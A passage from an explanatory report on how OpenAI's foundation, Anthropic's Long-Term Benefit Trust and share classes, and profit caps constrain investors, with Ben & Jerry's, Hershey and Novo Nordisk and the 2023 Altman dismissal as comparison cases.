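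The draft is still confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether it would change the Foundation's rights. US rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Under the current terms, a share sale could not remove the Foundation's control unless the Foundation agreed. OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to give public shareholders a new class of shares that voted on directors, and California would be entitled to notice of any charter amendment that materially weakened the Class N shares. But nine of the 11 Foundation directors considering that approval would also be helping to run the company selling the shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive the sale.

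Even with those rights intact, a listing would change the pressures on the directors. Public shareholders who couldn't elect them could still sell their shares. If the committee halted a major release and the price fell by a fifth, employees paid in stock would lose money and raising capital would become more expensive for OpenAI. The directors would know about shareholders' losses, even though they could not lawfully weigh them in a safety decision.

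A listing would also give outsiders some benefits. The prospectus would have to describe the charter, the Foundation's powers and directors' significant dealings with the company, and buyers could sue if it misled them. Shareholders would need far less stock to sue over the balancing duty.

Stock exchanges normally require most of a listed company's directors to be independent, but they exempt companies where one holder has more than half the votes for directors. OpenAI would probably qualify because the Foundation controls it. The memorandum requires an independent majority anyway, but it lets the PBC's board decide which outside interests could compromise a director's judgment.

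## Anthropic's trust and its power over the board

The charity responsible for OpenAI's mission existed before OpenAI's business did. Anthropic began in 2021 as a company with shareholders and no charity above it, so its founders had to create a body to protect its mission, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees now have the right to elect four of the company's seven directors.

### Why PBC status was not enough

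When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it argued that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) solved only part of the problem. The directors of a PBC may weigh the public's interests, but only shareholders can elect them, remove them or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Directors may therefore lose their seats for putting the public first, but they risk very little by ignoring it.

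The company based its case on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a deal. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's terms can bargain or go elsewhere, but someone harmed when a customer misuses the company's models had no contract to negotiate. Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to serve outsiders worse as externalities grow, and it thinks those from AI could be larger than any before.

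Anthropic expected the trustees to intervene only in extreme cases, for instance to make sure the company's leaders check a new model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. In everyday business, it thought profit and public benefit usually call for the same decisions. Its examples were about safety rather than sharing profits, although trustees could also choose directors who favored cheap access or large donations.

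### The trustees and their duties

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware allows people to set up to pursue a goal. Most trusts instead hold property for particular people, who can sue the trustees for mismanaging it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its purpose mirrors the company's own. The trustees must make sure that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Their duty to balance these aims is therefore much like that of Anthropic's directors, whereas the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe their loyalty to the mission alone.

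Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who can enforce it. The trust agreement gives that power to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. If the trustees neglected the public, only the company and these shareholders, whom the trustees are supposed to restrain, could sue them.

The trust has seats for five trustees, who must have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees have since chosen their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms renewable without limit. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. An executive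 can serve on it because the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's usual rules on independent directors.

The trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when complying would clearly take unreasonable effort. Without this right, part-time trustees would know little more than the directors chose to tell them.

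Only one of the five original trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving in October 2026. Shah chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other three trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October, and the fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was no longer listed.

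Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but none of the current four made a career in alignment research. The trustees need to recognize a director who can judge each model, though they don't need to judge the models themselves. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

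### How the trustees gained a majority

Anthropic's first investors agreed in 2021 to an early version of the trust called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, which was not due to elect a director until 2023. In 2023, the company replaced the committee with the trust and gave the trustees a new class of stock, Class T, with the power to elect directors. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised certain sums. They would elect a majority within four years regardless of how much Anthropic raised.

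Anthropic said the gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an experimental design. It also thought young companies often work best with few people to satisfy, but need more checks as their effects on society grow.

The board later expanded to seven seats, and Zinner dates the trustees' right to elect four of them to February 2026, well within the promised four years. But they have not always used it. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who had filled each seat in early October:

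| Who elected them | Directors |
| --- | --- |
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Investors with voting preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |
| The trustees | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one empty seat |

Jay Kreps had resigned from the board in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trustees and three others. The trustees' directors could no longer outvote the rest, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. The trustees had gone without their majority for more than four months because they had not found a replacement for Kreps.

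Zinner also notes that the trustees need additional approval to fill one of their four seats. Without it, they could again fill only three.

### The share classes after the public sale

Anthropic completed its sale of shares to the public on November 20, 2026. The company and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). The earlier record figure of $81.3 billion left out extra shares that the banks running the sale could choose to buy. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price.

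The October prospectus sets out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
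| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The general vote covers most questions that go to shareholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trustees don't choose. The new Class F share gives the founders their majority. Anthropic had to ask its shareholders to approve it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

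Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Together the founders own about 9% of the company, far less than their share of the voting power. Selling new stock does not dilute the Class F share, and the founders can give away most of their wealth, as all seven have pledged to do, without losing control.

A majority of the founders who remain in the holding company, currently four of seven, decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so public investors could decide the outcome. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. If only three were left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

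The public sale reduced outside investors' power over the board. In 2023 Anthropic had created a board seat for its newer investors to fill, and Razavi held it. Now the founders can decide the election for every seat the trustees don't fill. The company warned buyers of Class A shares that their votes would not normally change any result.

Investors with no votes can still have influence through contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A slower, more cautious release schedule could therefore cost Anthropic money from Google, even though Google has no vote. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

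### Who can remove a director

Suppose Reed Hastings, whom the trustees elected, opposes the release of a profitable model, and the founders want to remove him. They cannot use their 50.1% to do so, because only the trustees can normally remove a Class T director. If the trustees support Hastings, he stays, whatever the founders, employees and investors think.

The founders are just as secure in the other three seats. If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they could not remove him from the board, because the founders control his seat. But four directors chosen by the trustees would be a majority and could dismiss him as chief executive. If those four refused, the trustees could replace them with people who were willing.

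Replacing directors to settle a dispute would be slow and very public. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they cannot order Anthropic to delay a release. In the charter that loops examined, they were entitled to advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gave them time to speak to the directors or replace them, but they could not veto the step. Frazier found no rule requiring managers to leave the decision to release a dangerous model to the board.

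Employees cannot vote their Class E shares in ordinary elections of directors. Their main leverage is the threat to leave. The same threat from OpenAI's employees helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023.

Outside investors will gain some influence when the Class F share lapses, because holders of Class A shares will then decide the general vote. But the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. A hostile buyer might therefore need several annual meetings to win the three general seats, and the trustees would still fill the other four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

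### Who can take away the trust's powers

Winning a dispute over one director helps the trustees little if the other side can abolish their right to elect directors. The original design had three ways to change that right. The trustees and shareholders could agree on an amendment. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the right without the trustees' consent.

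Morley and colleagues describe the last route as a failsafe that protects shareholders from the trustees. Anthropic included it because it believed novel structures rarely work at the first attempt. The required supermajority rose as the trustees gained power. Accounts of the early charter put it at 75% and later 85%, which would let holders of just over 25% of the votes, and later just over 15%, block a change.

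This is a serious weakness in a commitment meant to restrain investors. If the trustees' directors were about to halt a product worth $300 billion to shareholders, almost every shareholder would have the same financial reason to vote against the trust, so even an 85% vote might be possible. The threshold protects the trust much better if people who care about the mission own a large block of stock. In June, Fortune (2026) still described a supermajority of investors as able to end the arrangement, and called this a "kill switch".

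By September 2026, the charter itself no longer contained such a switch. loops found that converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trustees and of supermajorities of several classes of shareholders, and concluded that any way to bypass the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was then secret. Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus the following month.

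Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus is that the founders can overrule the trust together with the employees. That would explain why Anthropic created the Class E stock, which has no financial value and which Popular AI describes as carrying votes on specified protections. On this reading, the outcome depends on who joins whom:

| Who wants to curb the trust | Who opposes it | Likely outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
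| Outside investors | Founders and employees | The trust keeps its powers |
| Founders and outside investors | Employees | The trust keeps its powers |
| Founders and employees | Outside investors | The trust loses |

The employees therefore have the deciding vote in a conflict between the founders and the trustees. They know the company well, and many of them joined because of its mission. But they also work under the founders and own shares that could lose value if the company makes a cautious decision. Rijo reports that employees who leave for a rival lose their voting stock, so those who do so because they distrust the founders cannot vote against them.

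The change makes the trust more secure against investors who want higher profits, but it does less to protect the mission from founders who have changed their minds about it and can bring the staff with them.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission comes to hold the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL. The public would then rely mostly on the balancing duty, which Anthropic created the trust to reinforce.

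### The argument that the trust is powerless

In 2024, critics on LessWrong argued that the trust might have no real power. Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority that could override the trustees. Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and nobody outside the company knew whether their shares would count toward that supermajority. If the threshold was low, the trustees could elect directors only as long as the investors allowed it.

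In one version of the worry, an activist investor would buy enough shares to help reach the threshold, vote the trust away, replace the managers with people who put profit first, and sell her stake after the price rose.

Defenders replied that some check on the trustees was reasonable, since nobody outside the trust elects them and they could prove foolish or corrupt. They also saw the shareholders' right to enforce the trust agreement as a normal feature of Delaware law that would matter only if the trustees broke their own rules. One proposed compromise was to give each shareholder votes equal to the square root of their shares. An investor with a million shares would have 1,000 votes, while 100 employees with 10,000 shares each would have 10,000 votes between them. This would favor broad agreement over a few rich holders, but a rich holder could get around it by having many companies each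 hold some of her shares.

Much of the original criticism has since been answered. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the share sale, Zinner reports, but their Class N stock has no general vote. The activist's plan fails as long as the founders hold the Class F share and don't side with her. The trustees have also used their main power by electing several directors.

The criticism was hard to answer for three years because the agreement was secret. Outsiders could not check it for a fatal loophole, so they had little reason to believe its promise. Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque.

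Whether the trustees would use their power against the founders is harder to judge. The trustees are not publicly known to have removed a director or forced Anthropic to give up something profitable. They might have had no reason to, or might have settled disagreements in private.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic's best-known costly decision came in its dispute with the US Defense Department, also called the Department of War, over surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei a deadline to drop the company's restrictions or lose a $200 million contract. Amodei refused. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department.

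If governance structure explained the difference, one might have expected OpenAI to hold out longer. Both companies were PBCs, but OpenAI's nonprofit appoints every director of the business, while Anthropic's trustees gained the right to elect a majority only that month. The pattern fits Goldblatt's view that the leaders' convictions mattered more, although two companies are a very small sample, and OpenAI disputes that it accepted weaker terms.

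Anthropic's structure could still have helped Amodei to refuse. The chief executive of an ordinary company with scattered shareholders might worry that angry investors would elect directors who would replace him. At Anthropic, outside investors had their own director in only one of seven board seats. But protection from investors lets leaders act on whatever convictions they hold, and it also exists at some ordinary companies. Mark Zuckerberg has similar freedom at Meta because he controls most of the shareholder votes.

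The contract itself was also a fairly small sacrifice. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning nearly as much revenue every day as the contract was worth. The supply chain designation was a greater threat, because it could discourage military contractors from using Anthropic's models. Even so, the refusal probably won Anthropic some goodwill among employees and customers who shared its concerns, which makes it harder to tell how much the company was willing to give up.

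The dispute did not test what Anthropic built the trust to do, because the pressure came from a government rather than from shareholders. The trustees also did not need to overrule the chief executive, who was already refusing. A better test would be a profitable decision that the founders wanted and the trustees thought dangerous. The nearest public example may be Anthropic's much-criticized revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company went ahead, and the trustees either agreed or did not stop it.

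## Whether people who override investors protect the mission

A mission guardian, such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit, can fail by giving in to people who want more profit, or by using its power so badly that it harms both the investors and the mission. Most critics expect guardians to give in. The law professor Roberto Tallarita wrote in 2023 that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" at a company that needs as much cash as OpenAI. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much, and that this has already happened at two companies.

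### How a mission gives way to profit

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies give up their social aims even when many shareholders support them. Suppose a shareholder would pay $1,000 to stop her company from polluting a river. A bidder who plans to pollute offers her $50 more than her shares are worth. If her decision has a one in 10,000 chance of settling the takeover, she values the expected harm from selling at 10 cents, so she sells. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins although most of them wanted a clean river. Directors who want to keep their jobs can anticipate this, so they start polluting before any bidder appears.

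A bidder could not win control of the board of OpenAI or Anthropic just by buying ordinary shares. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that both companies guarded against the wrong people. They paid employees and suppliers partly in shares, which created "superstakeholders" who want profit as much as any investor does and can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or computing power.

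Investors have leverage because the company will need more of their money, and venture capital firms often invest in stages. These firms count on a few enormous successes to make up for many failures, so they have a reason to favor risky strategies. SoftBank made new funding for OpenAI conditional on the company removing its limit on investors' profits, and Fried and Reiter think this condition was one reason for the restructuring.

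Commercial partners can be even harder to refuse. Microsoft was both a major investor in OpenAI and the supplier of its computing power, and Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Founders often start with mixed motives, and if investors and staff think a founder is irreplaceable, his threat to leave may stop the guardians from overruling him.

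Employees of an ordinary company have reason to fear the pursuit of profit, because it can mean lower wages or layoffs. Skilled AI researchers have less reason to fear it, because they can easily find another job and many own shares. In February 2024, Thrive Capital bought shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so employees who had kept their shares had seen their value nearly triple.

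Strong evidence shows that these groups have leverage, but it is less clear that they always use it to increase profit. Employees may want to get rich and also believe in the mission, and Anthropic's founders have often been more cautious than its customers would like. Guardians do not always yield either. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has formally delayed two models, apparently without resistance. The argument is most convincing when employees, investors and partners would all lose a great deal from the same decision.

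One remedy would be to pay employees in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record. But such awards typically run for three years, and a dangerous decision may take longer to cause harm. Whoever measured safety would also have great influence over employees' pay.

Another is cheap debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. If the debt converted into 10% of the company, the existing shareholders would be left with 90%, so abandoning the mission would pay only if it raised the company's value by more than about 11%, leaving aside the debt the company no longer had to repay. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* acknowledges that it would be difficult to find enough lenders who will accept a low return for the sake of the mission.

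### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. Its share price halved between 1993 and 1999, which attracted buyers. In 2000 the board accepted $43.60 a share from the consumer goods company Unilever, after Cohen and a group of investors had offered $38.

Unilever became the only shareholder but accepted unusual limits on its power. Ben & Jerry's would have an 11-member board, and nine of the directors would choose their own successors. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, who managed the staff.

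*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) reports that the agreement also included financial promises. Unilever would give $5 million to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, and the company would donate at least $1.1 million a year for ten years. The two sides agreed to develop measures of social performance and to try to make them grow faster than sales.

The arrangement mostly worked for about 20 years, although the independent directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008, for instance, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open.

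The relationship broke down over sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under license since the late 1980s. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements. Zinger kept selling there because Israeli law barred him from refusing customers based on their location. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned that sentence.

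At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and US senators criticized the company. Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to end, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent ownership of the business in Israel and the West Bank, with the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic trademarks.

The independent directors then sued Unilever for giving away part of the brand they were supposed to protect. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also agreed to support Palestinian almond farmers, and later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again,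 alleging that Unilever had withheld payments and censored statements about Gaza. Unilever denied censoring the company.

In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. A new nine-year term limit that counted past service forced out Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board.

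In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He ruled that the merger agreement did not let the directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, including over who sits on the board. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments.

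Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace its foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*). Cohen says the company added these directors improperly, while a spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement. The founders are now trying to separate the brand from Magnum. Magnum's quarterly revenue nevertheless rose by more than 12%, helped by a long European summer (Neerman, 2026, *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*).

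### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The board had full control of the for-profit arm. Investors in that arm had agreed that the mission came before profit, and OpenAI had advised them to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

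On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They gave few details but said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned in protest.

Microsoft and other investors, led by Thrive Capital, pressed the board to bring Altman back. An OpenAI executive argued that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman.

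By Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The signers included Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday. The employees stood to lose a lot of money, because outside investors were withdrawing from planned purchases of their shares and considering valuing the company at zero. On Wednesday the board agreed to Altman's return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

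*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these events show guardians are too weak, because profit-minded employees and Microsoft defeated a board with full legal control. Fried and Reiter instead conclude that guardians do too much. They say the directors nearly wiped out the investors and probably made OpenAI less safe, since Altman stayed while Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing companies.

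Both readings can be right. The directors had one drastic legal power, but they did not control the staff or computers that the company needed to survive. People in that position may tolerate too much for too long and then do something extreme. More limited powers, such as the safety committee's right to delay a model, let guardians act earlier and with less disruption.

It is also unclear how much safety concerns motivated the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI said that an outside law firm had attributed it to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, rather than to concerns about product safety. An ordinary board might also dismiss a chief executive whose word it no longer trusted. The directors' worst mistakes were arguably practical, since they hadn't won over the largest investor and couldn't give employees a convincing explanation. Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson than Fried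 and Reiter did. They argued in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves when under pressure to make a profit.

### Testing the argument that guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that the mission is too vague for anyone to measure how much a director has benefited humanity, so a company cannot pay her for doing it well. Investors cannot replace her for doing it badly, and she loses little of her own money if the company suffers. Fried and Reiter conclude that people who can override investors may cause "double trouble", harming investors while achieving the opposite of what they intended.

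The claims about incentives are largely correct, but they explain why guardians might impose heavy losses on investors much better than why guardians would damage their own mission. A director who cares about a cause and does not answer to investors still has every reason to choose a plan that works. In both cases the guardians seem to have overestimated their power, a kind of mistake that directors who answer to investors also make.

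Fried and Reiter suggest in a footnote that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. If so, a lack of accountability could be to blame, because an owner would probably have replaced them before they went so far.

Their evidence comes from very few companies. They identify only three in which guardians could override investors and the mission was sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. If each had a one-in-five chance of disaster, at least two of the three would still fail about 10% of the time, so two failures are a reason for concern but a poor basis for estimating the risk. The paper also discloses that Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes he discusses.

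The harm to investors is uncertain too. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement about Israel, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. But Unilever had just released disappointing results, and the news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Another report they cite links the chief executive's departure to a failed acquisition and the arrival of an activist investor. New York's sale, the best documented by a state, involved $111 million of Unilever stock, when the company was worth about $150 billion.

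The danger to OpenAI's investors was real but brief. Thrive Capital bought shares at a valuation of $80 billion only three months after the crisis.

Whether the Ben & Jerry's guardians defeated their own mission depends on what that mission was. Fried and Reiter point out that the company described its social mission as "nonpartisan", had sold ice cream in Israel for decades, and had previously focused on causes such as sustainable farming. These are good reasons to think the board went beyond its authority. But the mission statement also included eliminating injustice in "international communities" and supporting nonviolent ways to achieve peace.

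The board failed to stop the sales, and Zinger ended up in a stronger position. But he did not receive the English trademarks, and the directors won promises worth about $25 million over ten years for the groups and farmers they wanted to help. If Unilever and Magnum never pay much of that money, Fried and Reiter's verdict will look more accurate.

Van den Hoek views the history of Ben & Jerry's more favorably, judging that the directors' control over their own board proved "surprisingly resilient" in protecting the mission. The 20 years of relative peace and the factory in Waterbury support this view. But Magnum has since removed the directors, so they were less secure than Van den Hoek thought.

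Their removal also challenges Fried and Reiter's claim that these guardians are "fully insulated" from the owner. Fried and Reiter reply that the removal may be illegal and that everyone had treated the directors as impossible to remove for more than four years. The judge's August ruling weakens this reply but does not settle the matter. If the new eligibility rules stand, the owner will have had a way to remove the guardians all along, and Ben & Jerry's will look more like a case of guardians with too little power.

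Fried and Reiter also argue that guardians at one or two AI companies would do the public little good even if they behaved perfectly. If OpenAI's directors blocked a profitable but dangerous product, a competitor without guardians could sell it instead. This is a serious objection to relying on guardians for safety, particularly when rivals are only months behind. It applies less to sharing money. If a company gives a tenth of its profits to poor countries, a competitor can't undo the gift, though the company will have less to spend on competing.

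### A power to remove the guardians

Fried and Reiter favor a "kill switch" like the one in Anthropic's original design, which would have let a large enough majority of shareholders remove the guardians. After the failures at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, they expect any company that installs guardians to include such a switch.

Letting shareholders remove the guardians would reduce the risk of guardians behaving recklessly, but it would also discourage them from doing their job. Blocking a profitable product costs shareholders the same amount whether the guardians have prevented a disaster or misunderstood the evidence, so many shareholders will want to remove them in both cases.

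Fried and Reiter answer that investors probably wouldn't use the power if humanity were in danger. Most would not want to, and the rest might fear public anger or government action. This is plausible if the danger is obvious and shareholders would suffer too, but less so if experts disagree about the danger, or if the harm would fall mainly on people in another country or on workers who own no shares.

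Guardians who can override investors protect the mission least when it requires sharing the company's gains. Shareholders pay for every dollar the company gives away, and they face no catastrophe if it gives away nothing. A guardian whom shareholders can remove may be able to delay a dangerous model but is unlikely to insist on a large transfer of money.

### Companies that foundations have long controlled

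Nonprofits or charities have controlled some large companies for generations without a crisis like OpenAI's. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. A charitable trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes in Hershey, the chocolate company.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that research has found companies owned by foundations relatively successful at making a profit. The Danish scholar Steen Thomsen and colleagues have also found that these companies tend to survive longer than others. But founders often gave their companies to a foundation after the companies had already succeeded, so foundation ownership may not fully explain their performance.

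Fried and Reiter argue that these examples should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because at Hershey and Novo Nordisk the guardians' mission depends on profit.

| Company | What the guardians are supposed to do | How profit affects that mission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hershey | Support a school and its students | Pays for it |
| Novo Nordisk | Give the company a stable basis, and fund medical research and humanitarian causes | Pays for it |
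| Ben & Jerry's | Protect a social mission and the brand | Helps fund it, but can conflict with political stands |
| OpenAI | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | Helps fund it, but can conflict with safety and wide access |

They are broadly right, and recent events at Novo Nordisk fit their account. In late 2025, the chairman and six other directors left after disagreeing with the foundation over how quickly to change the board. The foundation wanted the company to respond faster to its commercial problems, so it used its power to improve the business rather than to sacrifice profit.

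Conflicts occur even at these companies. In 2002 Hershey's trustees planned to sell the company, and its share price rose by about a quarter. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because he thought it would harm the local community, and the trustees gave up. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. A sale would have helped the school's finances and the other investors, but not necessarily the town.

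Whether mission and profit conflict also depends on how guardians interpret the mission. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has humanitarian purposes, and cheaper medicines might serve them better than grants paid for by high prices. If its directors thought so, they would face a conflict much like the one at OpenAI. They mostly avoid it by treating the company as a source of money for good causes. Hershey and Novo Nordisk can also fund much of their growth from profits, whereas AI developers have to keep persuading investors to fund them.

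The research is mixed on how to choose guardians. Some of it suggests that foundations do better when their directors are separate from the company's managers, which is a reason to worry about the overlap between OpenAI's two boards. Other studies suggest that guardians do well when they think of themselves as "virtual owners" with a lasting stake in the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts that Anthropic's trustees can develop this attitude in one-year terms, although they can renew those terms indefinitely.

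OpenAI's nonprofit may come to resemble these older foundations. It received 26% of the company in the 2025 restructuring, so each $1 billion of profit its directors forgo reduces the value of its stake by roughly $260 million, money it could otherwise spend on charity. Fried and Reiter think this makes the directors less likely to sacrifice profit. That would make a repeat of 2023 less likely, but it would also give the directors a charitable reason to approve a profitable model they might otherwise have delayed.

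## Profit caps, foundation shares and donated stock

OpenAI's nonprofit has owned shares in the business since the 2025 restructuring. From 2019 until then, it had a right to whatever was left after investors received a fixed maximum return. Anthropic has no parent charity, but in October 2026 it announced a plan to put 5% of its shares into a fund to benefit the public. These arrangements concern who owns the profits, which affects incentives more directly than telling directors what to consider.

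### Why the last dollar matters

If a company worth $300 million owes a bank $100 million, its only shareholder has a residual claim on the other $200 million. She gains every dollar of any increase in the company's value. The bank gains nothing from growth but loses money if the company collapses, so it wants the company to be careful. The shareholder can lose at most $200 million and has no limit on her gains, so she is more willing to gamble. For this reason, banks often write limits on risky behavior into their loans.

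Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have a duty to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. But shareholders still own every dollar left after the company pays its debts, so they have as much reason to press for more profit as they would in an ordinary corporation. If additional profit belongs to a charity instead, investors have no financial reason to press for it, and this doesn't depend on the judgment of a director or court.

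Changing who has the residual claim on a company's profits does little to restrain an executive who wants to win a race or control a powerful technology. Investors whose profits are capped may also try to get the cap removed.

### OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI set up its limited partnership in 2019, it announced that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples. The Future of Life Institute notes that the limit also applied to employees' stakes.

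Very few investments return 100 times the original sum, so OpenAI's cap on investor returns at that level would have made no difference at an ordinary start-up. OpenAI set the cap in case artificial general intelligence (AGI) made the company far richer than any other in history.

The later terms are less certain. Fortune reported in 2023 that Microsoft's profit would be capped at $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion it had agreed to invest. Press reports said that OpenAI had changed its terms to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025. The Future of Life Institute described the size of the cap as "not transparent", which is a serious fault in a public promise because nobody outside the company could work out how much profit OpenAI had to make before the nonprofit received anything.

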